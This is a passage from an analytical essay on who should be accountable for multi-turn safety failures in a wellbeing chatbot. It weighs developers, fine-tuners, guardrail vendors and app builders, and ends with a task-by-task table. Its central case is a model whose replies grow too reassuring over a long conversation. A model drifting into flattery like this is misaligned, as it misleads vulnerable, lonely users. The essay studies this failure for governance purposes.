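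Knowledge is just as divided, since the company knows that its users are lonely and the fine-tuner knows what its training examples looked like. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each party the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than the others have. These include tasks for which a party has the "opportunity to develop capability", so the lack of a test for long conversations wouldn't excuse a developer from testing them.

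The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Applied to multi-turn safety, this principle would make the model's developer responsible for testing and the companies that build products on it responsible for monitoring. Suppose that testing a model in 1,000 long conversations costs $500 and that 2,000 companies build on it. The developer could run the test once, but if every company had to repeat it, they would spend $1 million between them. Monitoring is easier for the companies because each already handles its own users' messages, whereas the developer would need access to private conversations in 2,000 products.

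Somebody harmed by a chatbot also needs a defendant who can pay. A large developer usually has more money than a small builder, but a hobbyist who fine-tuned the model may have less than either. Ability to pay matters for legal liability and insurance, but it is a poor way to choose who should read flagged conversations, since a rich company may have no access to them.

Traceability means being able to reconstruct what happened. *Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots and similar machines, recommends a record that connects the model's version with its decisions, its safety settings, later updates and any human intervention. For a chatbot, the equivalent record would include the standing instructions, the part of the conversation history the model received and the guardrail's verdicts. Only the builder can assemble this whole record, though the builder depends on suppliers to label their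 versions accurately.

### Testing four allocations

The criteria favour different parties, so it helps to test each way of assigning responsibility on four versions of the wellbeing case. In all four, the replies gradually become too reassuring.

- The company uses the base model exactly as its developer published it.
- The company uses a version that somebody fine-tuned on harmless, supportive conversations.
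- The company relies on a guardrail that reads one message at a time.
- The user downloads the model and talks to it on her own laptop, with no company in between.

**The developer owns it.** Many experts would probably start with the developer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds about who should address 24 kinds of risk. Developers of general-purpose models received median scores of 4 or 5 on a 1-to-5 scale for nearly all of the risks, while users and other affected people received at most about 3. One participant wrote that "upstream" actors were the best place to intervene, by analogy with social media platforms.

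The case for this is that improving the model can protect the users of every product built on it. But the survey covered AI in general, and Saeri and colleagues counted the ability to address a risk as part of responsibility. An open-weight developer loses much of that ability at release. Saeri and colleagues also argue that downstream action comes too late, but that argument concerns the most severe harms, such as cyberattacks. A builder can often interrupt a conversation that is slowly going wrong.

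This allocation suits the unmodified model fairly well, because the developer could have found the decline and trained the model to avoid it. It makes little sense for the fine-tuned version, where the developer would answer for training it never saw, or for a guardrail it didn't know about. A developer also can't prepare for every use of a general-purpose model, because many are hard or impossible to foresee (*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, 2025), although emotional support is foreseeable. The developer is the only supplier the woman with the laptop is certain to have, but it can do nothing for her once she has the file.

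**The application builder owns it.** This answer works well for the single-message guardrail, because the company chose the guardrail and decided what to send it. With the unmodified model, the company could also discover the decline by testing its app.

If only the builder is responsible, nobody else has a reason to help. The developer could skip the $500 test and leave 2,000 builders to run their own, and the fine-tuner could keep quiet about a decline it had noticed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the companies deploying a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, even though they adapt it for the settings where harm occurs. When people run a model themselves, there is no builder to hold accountable.

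**Each party owns its own layer.** This answer is closest to how responsibility is divided in cloud computing, and it seems the fairest because no company answers for another's work. It also gives the fine-tuner a clear duty to compare its version of the model with the original.

But every layer can meet its own standard while the product fails. Suppose again that a fine-tuned model is unsafe only when the application cuts off the start of the conversation. The fine-tuner could test its model with the full history, the builder could test the shortened history with the original model, and neither would find a problem. Under a strict split, neither has to test the combination that users will get. The single-message guardrail creates a similar gap, because it can work as its vendor describes while nobody checks the conversation as a whole.

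**The builder owns multi-turn safety by default, and its suppliers have fixed duties.** The builder is accountable for the safety of the whole conversation, including anything nobody else has taken on. The suppliers can't pass their own duties down the supply chain. The model developer tests long conversations and discloses the results, the fine-tuner repeats the tests, the guardrail vendor discloses how much of a conversation its product assesses, and the host announces changes.

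If the company uses the unmodified model, it must monitor its chats, and the developer has failed if it never tested long ones. If the company uses the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuner must report any decline, but the company must still test the combination it sells. The vendor must disclose the guardrail's limits, and the company must make up for them. The woman on her laptop is only partly protected, because the developer's duties still apply but nobody monitors the conversation.

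| Allocation | Unmodified model | Harmless fine-tune | Single-message guardrail | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns it | Good before release, weak afterwards | Poor, because it didn't do the fine-tuning | Poor, because it didn't choose the guardrail | Partial, through training and warnings |
| Builder owns it | Good, but each builder repeats the tests | Partial, because the fine-tuner need not help | Good | None |
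| Strict split by layer | Partial, with nobody following the whole chat | Good, unless the cause is a combination | Poor, because the guardrail may work as described | Partial, as for the developer |
| Builder by default, with fixed duties on others | Good | Good, if the fine-tuner reports honestly | Good | Partial, as for the developer |

These ratings are judgements based on the five criteria, since nobody has compared the four allocations in practice. Having a default owner rates highest because every part of the conversation then has an owner, while the developer still runs the cheap, early tests. It also fits most of the frameworks. CoSAI already makes application developers accountable for application safety, and the Cloud Security Alliance's "Agent Owner" is a similar idea.

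### The verdict on the wellbeing app

The company that offered the app is accountable for the 80-message conversation. It invited people to write about stress and loneliness, and it could have read the whole chat or had software check it, but it did neither. Buying a guardrail was sensible, but the company still needed to find out whether the guardrail could recognise a problem that developed gradually.

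The base model developer and the fine-tuner also failed if they skipped tests of long conversations or withheld the results. The guardrail vendor failed too if it misled the company about what its product could detect. On the facts given, the host did what it had promised. The user did nothing wrong by continuing to talk.

If the user became ill and sued, a court might divide the cost quite differently, especially if a supplier had hidden what it knew.

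### Who is accountable for each task

The table assigns one accountable party to each task. The last column separates what existing frameworks and laws support from what is inferred from the criteria.

| Task | Accountable party | What others owe | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model in long conversations before release | Base model developer | Fine-tuners and builders report problems they find | Partnership on AI gives safety tests to developers. Testing long conversations is an inference. |
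| Testing the finished product before launch | Application builder | Suppliers share their test results | CoSAI gives application safety to the builder. Testing long conversations is an inference. |
| Disclosing known limits, including the longest conversation tested | Publisher of each model or guardrail | Fine-tuners pass on warnings that still apply | CoSAI and Partnership on AI require documentation of models. The rest is an inference. |
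| Retesting after fine-tuning | Fine-tuner | The developer publishes its tests so that others can repeat them | Inference |
| Monitoring sessions | Application builder | The vendor explains how much its guardrail reads | Partnership on AI names the developer as well. Giving it to the builder alone is an inference. |
| Referring users in crisis to help | Application builder | The developer trains the model to recognise a crisis | Law in California and New York for the builder's duty. The developer's is an inference. |
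| Reporting incidents to suppliers | Application builder | Suppliers provide a channel and warn other users | Partnership on AI gives reporting channels to several parties. A single owner is an inference. |
| Publishing fixes and warnings | Supplier of the faulty component | Platforms help to spread the warning | CoSAI for models. The rest is an inference. |
| Adopting an update and retesting the product | Application builder | The host gives notice and keeps the old version available for testing | Inference |

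A test of the model can't replace a test of the product. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes safety tests for finished applications, but warns that such tests could shift the burden away from model developers and insists that both kinds of test are necessary.

The table differs from CoSAI's on fine-tuning, where CoSAI makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible for doing the work. CoSAI counts a company that significantly modifies a model for distribution as a model provider, so the tables differ only for some fine-tuners, such as a builder that retrains a model for its own app. The base model developer can't reasonably answer for that training, and the builder can run the comparison.

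Updates need two owners because the developer can publish a safer model, but only the builder can decide to adopt it and check that the app still works.

When someone runs a model on their own, nobody is responsible for the tasks assigned to the builder. A company that supplies the chat program could take on a few of them, such as showing the developer's warnings and suggesting a new conversation after a certain number of replies. Monitoring the conversation would take away the privacy that may have led the person to run the model at home.

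### Would the builder become a liability sink?

The hardest objection to answer is that this arrangement would leave the smallest company with nearly all the responsibility, even though it looks balanced. A developer could satisfy its duties with a brief test and a line in the model card, while the builder would be responsible for whatever remained. The builder has no contract with the developer under which it could demand more, and it is the company that users know and can most easily sue. It could end up in much the same position as the safety driver in the Uber case.

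A court can still hold a supplier liable for a defective component. The builder can also reject a model that has no test results for long conversations, or limit chats to the length it has tested.

Making the builder the default owner, with fixed duties for others, depends on suppliers doing their part. Much of the supplier column is currently good practice without legal force, and a builder may find that no suitable model comes with the information it needs. Until buyers, platforms or regulators insist on the suppliers' duties, this arrangement would in practice be much like making the builder own everything. That is a strong reason to make the developer's tests and disclosures compulsory. Moving monitoring from the builder to a supplier would not help, because no supplier could do it as well.
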